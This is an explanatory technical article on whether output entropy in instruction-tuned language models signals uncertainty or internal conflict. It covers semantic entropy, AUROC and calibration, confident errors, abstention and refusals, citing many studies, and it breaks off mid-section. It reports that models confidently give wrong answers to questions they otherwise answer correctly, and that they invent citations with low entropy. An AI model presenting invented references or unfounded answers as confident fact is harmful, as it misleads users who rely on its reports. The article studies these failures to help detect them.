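# Output entropy as a sign of uncertainty or internal conflict in instruction-tuned language models

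## What does the entropy of a model's output measure?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy takes little computation and can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so researchers use it for many purposes. They treat high entropy as a sign of doubt when they flag statements that are probably false, or when they end a model's reasoning once entropy stops falling.

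Some researchers interpret output entropy as a possible sign of internal conflict. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's choices in moral scenarios had higher entropy when its internal representations of two ethical theories disagreed, but cautions that this correlation does not show that the disagreement caused the higher entropy.

People often confuse three claims about entropy, any one of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that entropy separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. The second is that the probabilities used to calculate it are accurate, so that answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The third is that entropy shows what is happening inside the network.

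### From scores to entropy

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. A formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948 then reduces the whole list of probabilities to one number:

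H = −Σ p log p

The surprisal of a token with probability p is −log p, which is large for improbable tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal over the distribution, with each token weighted by its probability. Both are measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair six-sided die has about 2.58 bits.

Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the leading token contributes 0.137 bits and each of the others 0.216, for an entropy of about 0.57 bits. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is about 1.57 bits, just short of the maximum for three options. The same token leads in both cases, so a program that always picks the most probable token would print the same text despite the difference in entropy.

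Temperature changes the output distribution, and therefore its entropy, even when the network and its logits stay the same. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. The first example's entropy of 0.57 bits becomes about 1.2 bits at T = 2 and 0.06 bits at T = 0.5. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, say that choosing another temperature amounts to using another language model. An entropy figure means little without the temperature, so *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) includes the temperature in its definition.

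Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. For example, logits of 10, 7 and 7 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2, −1 and −1. If the overall level carries information about how familiar a question is, entropy does not reflect it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) therefore works from the raw logits, and can distinguish some cases with the same entropy.

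Output entropy measures how spread out the model's distribution over replies is, not how uncertain the event itself is. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a coin and calculated the entropy from the probabilities behind its reply. The model replied "heads" in all ten runs, and the entropy averaged 0.0002 bits, or 0.0083 bits when the prompt specified a fair coin. Asked to roll a six-sided die, it always replied "4", with an entropy of 0.28 bits, while a real die has 2.58. These figures are slightly too low because the companies' interfaces reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, so the researchers had to group the rest together.

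### Tokens, strings and answers

"The entropy of the output" can refer to several quantities. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position, and researchers usually average it over all positions in a response. *LProp* (2026) compares a number of such measures, including token entropy and the average negative log-probability of a response, which averages the surprisals of only the tokens the model wrote.

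Entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while surprisal depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote. A token with a probability of 0.4 has a surprisal of 1.32 bits, however the remaining 0.6 is distributed. If one other token holds all of that 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If sixty other tokens hold 0.01 each, the entropy is about 4.5 bits.

Neither quantity accounts for meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a model that may reply "The capital of France is Paris" or "It's Paris". The two replies state the same fact but get different token-level scores, so a model that is entirely sure of the fact can look very unsure. If a model's only possible replies are "Paris", "It's Paris", "That's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", all equally likely, the entropy over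 strings is 2 bits. The answer entropy, which is the entropy over final answers regardless of wording, is 0 because all four replies give the same answer.

Averaging over tokens does not fix this, and it also makes the score depend on the reply's length. If each word counts as one token and the end-of-reply marker is left out, all 2 bits sit at the first position, because the four replies differ in their first word and the rest of each reply is then certain. The one-word reply "Paris" therefore averages 2 bits per token and "The capital is Paris" averages 0.5, although the same model is giving the same answer. A model that always begins "The capital is" and then ends with "Paris" or "Madrid" at even odds averages 0.25 bits per token.

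| Possible replies | Entropy over strings | Average token entropy of "The capital is Paris" | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four phrasings of "Paris" | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| One phrasing, ending in "Paris" or "Madrid" | 1 bit | 0.25 bits | 1 bit |

The model that is uncertain which capital to name has the lower entropy by both measures that ignore meaning, because the three predictable words in its answer dilute the uncertainty in the capital's name.

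Answer entropy is thus the better candidate for measuring doubt about a fact, but researchers can't compute it directly. The token entropies along one response cover only the path the model happened to take. Herbold and Lemmerich imagine a prompt after which a model starts with "foo" or "bar", each with a probability of 0.49. We can't tell from a response that starts with "foo" how the model would have continued from "bar", and answer entropy has to account for both branches. With a vocabulary of some 200,000 tokens, there are soon too many branches for a computer to list. Researchers therefore estimate answer entropy from samples, most often as semantic entropy, which groups sampled responses by meaning. They also have to decide which responses count as the same answer. Herbold and Lemmerich mention "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough", which a computer comparing strings would treat as different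 answers even though most people would want to count them as the same city.

### From base model to assistant

What these numbers mean depends on how the model learned its probabilities. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that this kind of training pulls the model's distribution towards that of the training data. To the extent that training succeeded, a base model's entropy can therefore be read as reflecting how varied the continuations of similar text are.

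A base model is a poor assistant, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?". A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

Developers get from one to the other by several methods, which they usually combine:

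- Supervised instruction tuning keeps the objective of predicting the next token but applies it to example responses to prompts.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of which response to a prompt is better. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, and training then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.
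- Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It adjusts the language model on them directly, without a reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with an automatic check. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, a response earns a reward if, say, its final answer matches the known solution of a mathematics problem, and nothing otherwise.

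Training recipes for instruction-tuned models have changed considerably. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind the classic 2022 recipe, used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for its reward model, and 31,000 more for RLHF. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then finished with RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 centred its training on large-scale RLVR, and some 2026 recipes train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. "Instruction-tuned" covers all of these, so a finding about entropy in one model may not apply to another.

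Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning probably also affect entropy differently. Instruction tuning still fits the model's probabilities to text, token by token. Reinforcement learning scores whole responses, and the score depends only on the response, not on how the model distributed its remaining probability over the alternatives. After reinforcement learning, entropy no longer has the natural interpretation it has in a base model, so researchers have to measure what it tracks.

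They can do this properly only with access to the intermediate versions. Developers who publish weights usually release only those of the finished model. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, a family of models released with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It includes a variant, RL-Zero, in which reinforcement learning starts from the base model without prior instruction tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this family, its predecessor OLMo 2 and the similarly open Apertus 1.5 to follow changes from one stage of training to the next.

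### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right. It gives a probability of 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. These probabilities separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, so anyone who rechecks every answer below 0.97 will catch all 40 errors and recheck nothing else. But the probabilities are badly calibrated, because the answers given 0.95 are always wrong. The entropy is 0.08 bits for each right answer and 0.29 bits for each wrong one. Entropy therefore also separates the two groups perfectly, even though it is low for both and every mistake is a confident error.

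The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model above has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

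Calibration is about the numbers themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it in the standard way: among the answers that a model gives with confidence p, a fraction p should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the shortfall. It sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group m, and weights each gap by the number of answers nₘ in the group:

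ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For the model above, with one group at 0.99 and one at 0.95, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.39. A calibrated model would score 0. If a wider group holds all 100 answers, the average confidence is 0.974, the accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE is 0.37. The result depends somewhat on the grouping, one of the weaknesses that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list.

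A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score.

Real models show milder versions of both. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found that their confidence separated right from wrong answers well, but their ECE was high. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with good calibration but mediocre ranking, with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. The model could lower its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but only if it also withheld 52% of its correct ones. Its AUROC is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that they consider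 usual for factual questions.

Of the two tests, only AUROC works on entropy directly, because it needs only a score that ranks answers. ECE compares probabilities with observed frequencies, and an entropy of 0.57 bits is not a probability. When researchers say that a model's entropy is miscalibrated, they nearly always mean the probabilities from which they computed it.

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included some, but the practice did not become common.

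### Four readings of a high value

Suppose a model's next-token distribution is split evenly between two tokens, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. A reader might interpret this in any of four ways.

A model may spread its probability over several tokens because they begin different wordings of the same answer, as when "It" and "The" both lead to Paris. The question may also have several good answers. Toney-Wails and Wails used a list of 39 Shakespeare plays, and a model that was asked to pick one and chose evenly among them would have an entropy of 5.29 bits without lacking any knowledge. Or the model may not know the answer, and divide its probability between two plausible birth years for an obscure painter. Statisticians call this last kind of uncertainty, which more data could remove, epistemic. They call uncertainty that lies in the question itself aleatoric.

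The remaining possibility is internal conflict, in which two or more processes or representations inside the model favour incompatible outputs for the same input. The term comes from the psychology of attention and does not imply feelings. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour, while the habit of reading favours the answer "red". A language model could have a similar conflict if its training data contained two contradictory records of the same fact. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies such cases, in which probability moves to competing tokens in the network's late layers.

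Psychologists have never fully agreed on what "conflict" means. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* argues that the standard definition, the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, is too vague because "incompatible" might cover only responses that contradict each other, or any two responses that a person could give. The narrower sense is more useful for language models, since "Paris" and "Madrid" are incompatible as answers to one question but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are not. *An information theory account of cognitive control* suggests that the difference between conflict and no conflict in tasks like Stroop's can be defined as a difference in uncertainty, or entropy. Under that definition, it would be trivially true that entropy reveals conflict in language models. The claim is worth testing only if "conflict" refers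 to something inside the network that researchers can look for separately, and "entropy" refers to the spread of the model's outputs.

Output entropy is calculated from a list of probabilities, without regard to which answer each probability belongs to. A model that gives 0.9 to Paris and 0.05 each to Lyon and Madrid has an entropy of 0.57 bits. If the model gives 0.9 to Madrid and 0.05 each to Lyon and Paris, the entropy is still 0.57 bits. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues make the same point about change over time, proving that a model's answer entropy can fall while the right answer becomes no more probable. They see no reason in principle why a quantity defined entirely by the model's own distribution should correspond to the truth. There is also no reason in principle why it should correspond to any particular process inside the network. Whether entropy tracks either one depends on the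 particular model and how its developers trained it, so any such link has to be shown with evidence.

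## How well does entropy separate right answers from wrong ones?

In most published tests, a model's wrong answers have higher entropy than its right ones more often than chance. Someone who can check only some of the answers will therefore find more errors by starting with the highest-entropy ones than by choosing at random. But some wrong answers have very low entropy, and these cause most of the problems when a system has to be reliable.

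### From samples to semantic entropy

A measure of doubt about facts should ignore differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Group the responses that have the same meaning. Two responses belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A smaller language model judges this with the question in view, which allows "Paris" to match "The capital of France is Paris".
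3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group, and take the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of group c. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the two Paris answers gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would have been grouped, and the semantic entropy would also have been 1.36 bits.

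Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) adds a discrete version, which uses each group's share of the samples in place of its probability. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and six responses name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten name Sydney, the semantic entropy is zero, even though the answer is wrong.

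Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of answer entropy. The lowest possible estimate above zero is 0.47 bits, for a split of nine to one. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.05 has an answer entropy of 0.29 bits, but about 60% of the time all ten samples will be Canberra and the estimate will be zero.

The grouping step also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 responses they had labelled by hand, and it was right in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe an error that comes from the definition itself, which requires answers in the same group to entail each other. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some responses gave the date as 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the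 algorithm counted two different answers and flagged a correct response as doubtful.

### The evidence in favour

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model has to answer trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it can read a passage that contains the answer. For the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than entropy over strings on both.

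Entropy separates right answers from wrong ones because the model's samples fall into more groups when it is wrong. On TriviaQA, the ten samples for each question fell into an average of 1.89 groups when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.27 and 1.77, and counting gave a lower AUROC of 0.66.

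These were base models, and instruction tuning could have changed the result. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

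The study also compared semantic entropy with two methods that learn from labelled examples. One showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the best of them was true, which gave an AUROC of 0.698. The other was a classifier that predicted correctness from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. It scored 0.687, and did worse still on types of questions missing from its training data. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it doesn't have this weakness.

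Farquhar and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing confabulations from other errors. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Semantic entropy can detect only confabulations. Since it predicted errors in general well, confabulations were probably a large share of these models' errors.

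Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is a single letter. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five collections of such questions. They measured the probability of the chosen letter, which usually falls as entropy rises. This probability was too high in most models, but it still helped to identify errors, especially in models that answered more questions correctly. Falcon 7B got 29% of the questions right and had an AUROC of 0.518, which is close to chance, while GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.855. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

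Accuracy doesn't fully explain how well a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757. Plaut and colleagues also tried the largest raw logit, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards. It did worse than the softmax probability in 10 of the 12 models for which they could obtain logits.

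How well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the subject. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the answer token on about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with 14 categories and ten options for most questions. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.73 in biology, 0.55 in mathematics and 0.50 in law. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 0.83 in biology, 0.73 in mathematics and 0.69 in law. For a Mistral model, it was 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering, so the model's wrong answers had slightly lower entropy than its right ones.

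Sychev and colleagues attribute the differences to reasoning, arguing that entropy works on questions that test knowledge but fails on those that require reasoning. Their data support this only weakly. They had another language model sort the questions by how much reasoning they required. Between the questions that needed little reasoning and those that needed a lot, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.73 for the large Qwen model and from 0.59 to 0.53 for Phi-4. Both drops are about 0.06, much smaller than the gap of about 0.20 between the two models. Law had the lowest score of all the categories for Phi-4 and the second lowest for the large Qwen model, which the reasoning account doesn't obviously explain.

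### Four small models compared

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the result depends on the model. The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). Each model answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model judged that answer right or wrong. Each model also gave ten more answers per question at a temperature of 1, which the researchers used to calculate discrete semantic entropy.

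The researchers compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. The probe used the activations at the last token before the answer began. It was trained on 700 questions for which the researchers knew whether the model's answer was right. A second small classifier combined the probe's output with the entropy. The table gives each method's AUROC on the 150 held-out questions.

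| Questions | Model | Answers right | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
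| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |

The TriviaQA figures for semantic entropy have standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.04 because there were so few test questions. The order of Qwen and Ministral therefore means little, but the gap between Llama and Gemma is probably real. Ministral answered the most TriviaQA questions correctly, yet semantic entropy worked better on Llama and Qwen, so its performance doesn't follow model accuracy.

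Phillips and colleagues also tested the average surprisal of a single answer, which needs no extra samples. Its mean AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.66 on each of the three collections, but for Gemma on TriviaQA it was 0.504, no better than guessing. In these models, most of the useful information came from comparing several answers.

### Confident errors

Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of zero because all ten samples had the same meaning. Some of these answers were right, and others were confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives with low entropy. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so a system that relies on semantic entropy has to accept all of these answers or none.

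The probe did give these answers different scores, often estimating a higher risk for the wrong ones. Qwen's activations therefore contained some information about correctness that its ten samples did not reveal. The two scores correlated moderately on TriviaQA, at 0.34 to 0.54 across the four models, so combining them can help.

Some of the ties at zero may come from taking only ten samples. With a hundred samples, an answer that the model gives 95% of the time would nearly always get a score above zero. More samples wouldn't help with a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time.

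Semantic entropy does worse than simpler measures in some models, which may be because token probabilities still vary a little when all the samples agree. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared 17 detection methods on ten models and eight collections of questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.555 on TriviaQA and ranged from 0.530 to 0.645 across all eight collections. Average token entropy from a single response did better on all eight, with 0.622 on TriviaQA and up to 0.748 elsewhere. For Llama 3 8B, average token entropy did better on five of the eight.

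This conflicts with the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones much better than entropy that ignores meaning. The two experiments used different models and different judges of correctness, and some of the newer models made very few errors on the easier collections, which makes the separation hard to measure. But the results differ too much to assume that a figure of 0.79 would hold for another model.

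Villani and colleagues also compared the distributions of token entropy in right and wrong answers. The distributions differed in both shape and average, so the researchers built a score from the mean and the highest token entropy in a response. But the differences were small, with a median effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.19, so the distributions mostly overlapped. If they coincide completely, as they might when a model has learned from false data, no test based on token entropy can separate right answers from wrong ones.

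Models make confident errors when they have learned something false, but they also make them about facts they have learned correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of the second kind in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again with a different introduction, such as a message from a child who wanted help with a school project. For the questions that the model now got wrong, they measured its certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

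Simhi and colleagues counted answers as certain using the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. This alone proves little, because any imperfect score will put some errors on the wrong side of its threshold. The stronger evidence is that the same confident errors recurred under different prompts more often than chance would explain. The researchers compared the child's message with another introduction, in which a student called Bob tries to pass a test. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 36% when they measured certainty by probability, against 8% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 19% against 7%.

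Instruction-tuned models were more confident in their wrong answers than the corresponding base models. About 20% of wrong answers from the base version of Mistral began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version began with one that had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was about as confident in its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter one, and in some cases slightly more.

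In these cases, the model had given the right answer six times out of six, so it had the information, but with a different introduction it gave a wrong answer with high probability. Low entropy showed that one answer dominated the output under that prompt, but not that the model lacked a better one.

### Abstaining to meet an error target

Confident errors matter most in selective prediction, where a system answers only if its risk score is below a threshold. Developers set a maximum error rate for the answers given, then use questions with known answers to find the threshold that lets the system answer as many questions as possible without exceeding that rate. The share of questions the system answers is its coverage.

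For modest aims, abstaining when the score is low works well even if the score is imperfect. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. They chose a threshold using only 20 labelled questions, and abstaining below it substantially improved the models' results.

An entropy threshold may be unable to meet a strict target for the error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Semantic entropy is zero for 480 of the right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers will accept all 600 with zero entropy, of which 20% are wrong. If the target is 5%, lowering the threshold further won't help, because the system would then reject every answer. Accepting a random subset of these zero-entropy answers would reduce coverage but leave the expected error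 rate at 20%.

The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem. If entropy ranks the other 400 answers perfectly, the AUROC in this example is 0.82, about the same as for Ministral on TriviaQA. The AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while meeting a strict target depends only on the answers with the lowest entropy.

Phillips and colleagues found such a floor. For Ministral on BioASQ, no entropy-based method brought the error rate down to 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of the questions. When the researchers set the threshold to meet a strict target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought the actual error rates closer to the targets.

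In the example above, a probe helps if it can separate right from wrong among the 600 answers that have the same entropy. If it can pick out 300 of them with only 15 wrong, the system reaches its 5% target at 30% coverage.

Adding a probe helps less consistently than that one case suggests. Phillips and colleagues say that the combined score generally improves on entropy alone. This is true for average surprisal, where the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. For semantic entropy, the probe raised it in only five, all with Qwen or Gemma. For Llama and Ministral, semantic entropy alone had the higher AUROC on all three question sets.

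Results for meeting target error rates are similarly mixed. Phillips and colleagues measured the average gap between target and actual error rates for targets from 5% to 30%. On TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced Gemma's gap from 21.5 percentage points to 5.7. On BioASQ, it increased Qwen's from 19.7 points to 38.9. On MedicalQA, where the models got about four in five questions wrong, even the smallest gap was 19.6 points, for Ministral with semantic entropy alone.

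Unlike semantic entropy, a probe needs someone to label several hundred answers for each model, and it may fail on questions different from those it was trained on, as the classifier tested by Farquhar and colleagues did. But a probe used alone needs only one pass through the network, while semantic entropy needs about ten extra responses and a comparison of their meanings. Developers who want to combine the two have to test the combination on their own model and kind of question.

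### Refusals and invented citations

The questions so far have all had correct answers. Questions without one are a further test, because a reliable model should decline to answer them. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions with verifiable answers and 100 without, such as questions about fictional diseases, people who never existed and future events. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models.

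They used this result to calculate how much checking would help. With no checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning they gave a right answer or refused where no answer existed. If a checker reviewed the 20% of responses with the highest entropy and replaced any invented answers with a refusal, the figure rose to 86.7%. Reviewing the longest 20% instead, on the grounds that invented answers tend to be wordy, raised it to 82.8%.

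Mason and Anand also describe two situations in which entropy misleads. One is when a model has learned in training to say it doesn't know. It then does so with low entropy, which looks the same as a confident correct answer. Semantic entropy has the same problem, since ten refusals would all fall into one group. This does no harm if the only goal is to find false statements, because the refusal is the right response. But it means that low entropy doesn't show that the model knows the answer, and that entropy becomes less useful for finding unanswerable questions as developers get better at teaching models to refuse them.

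The other is a request for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones, the reverse of the usual relationship. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily produce text in the format of a reference, with a common surname and a recent year, while a real reference requires specific details that appeared rarely in the training data. A checker who started with the highest entropy would therefore look at the real references first. Looking references up in a database works better. When Mason and Anand used such a lookup for citations and entropy for everything else, and checked 30% of the responses, the share of acceptable ones rose from 90.2% to 91.8%. The gain was small because few of the questions involved citations.

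The reversal also weakens Mason and Anand's argument for entropy. They hold that standard training ties entropy to correctness because the network computes its confidence and its choice of token together, and so can't learn to be confident while writing wrong tokens. Training does reward a model for giving high probability to the tokens that came next in its data, but a false reference in the right format or a popular misconception can also be highly probable as text.

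TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions with 817 questions that many people would get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy can't detect errors of this type, since a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every sample. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained a classifier to find wrong answers to 772 of these questions, using token probabilities and features of the model's attention and hidden layers. For the multilingual model Aya 23 8B, right and wrong answers formed fairly distinct groups, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.83. For Qwen2.5 14B, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily when the researchers plotted these features in two dimensions. The researchers did not test entropy alone, but their features included more information about the model than entropy does, so entropy would probably not have separated Qwen's answers much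 better.

### Larger models and longer answers

The experiments on confident errors mostly used small models. Phillips and colleagues caution that larger ones may fail differently, and the evidence on size is mixed. Plaut and colleagues found that the ranking improved as models became more accurate, while Farquhar and colleagues found little change between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Mason and Anand tested five more models through their providers' interfaces, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. Their AUROCs for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. They had probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, so their entropy measurements were rough.

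Outside researchers can't easily extend these tests to the most capable models. Mason and Anand point out that the companies behind these models typically provide text without token probabilities. Researchers can still compute discrete semantic entropy, which requires only repeated responses.

Nearly all the tests also used answers of a sentence or less. A longer response contains many claims, some true and some false, and two responses to the same request may simply mention different facts. To deal with this, Farquhar and colleagues divided GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each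 claim was true. But the set of claims was small, and the method requires many more responses than a short question does. In multi-step reasoning, entropy also changes along the way, and Phillips and colleagues leave open whether confident errors are as common there as in short answers.

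## When does high entropy mean something other than ignorance?

Researchers have mostly tested entropy as an error detector on questions with one right answer. A model that has learned the answer should put most of its probability on it, so a wide spread across different answers usually means that the model hasn't learned it. But many ordinary requests allow more than one good answer. "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three right answers. The answer to "Who won the World Cup?" depends on which World Cup the person means. "Pick a random number from 1 to 30" calls for a wide spread, whatever the model has learned.

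### What grouping by meaning leaves

Free choice of wording is the easiest source of spread to remove. The entropy over strings is the sum of two parts:

H(strings) = H(meanings) + average H(wordings within a meaning)

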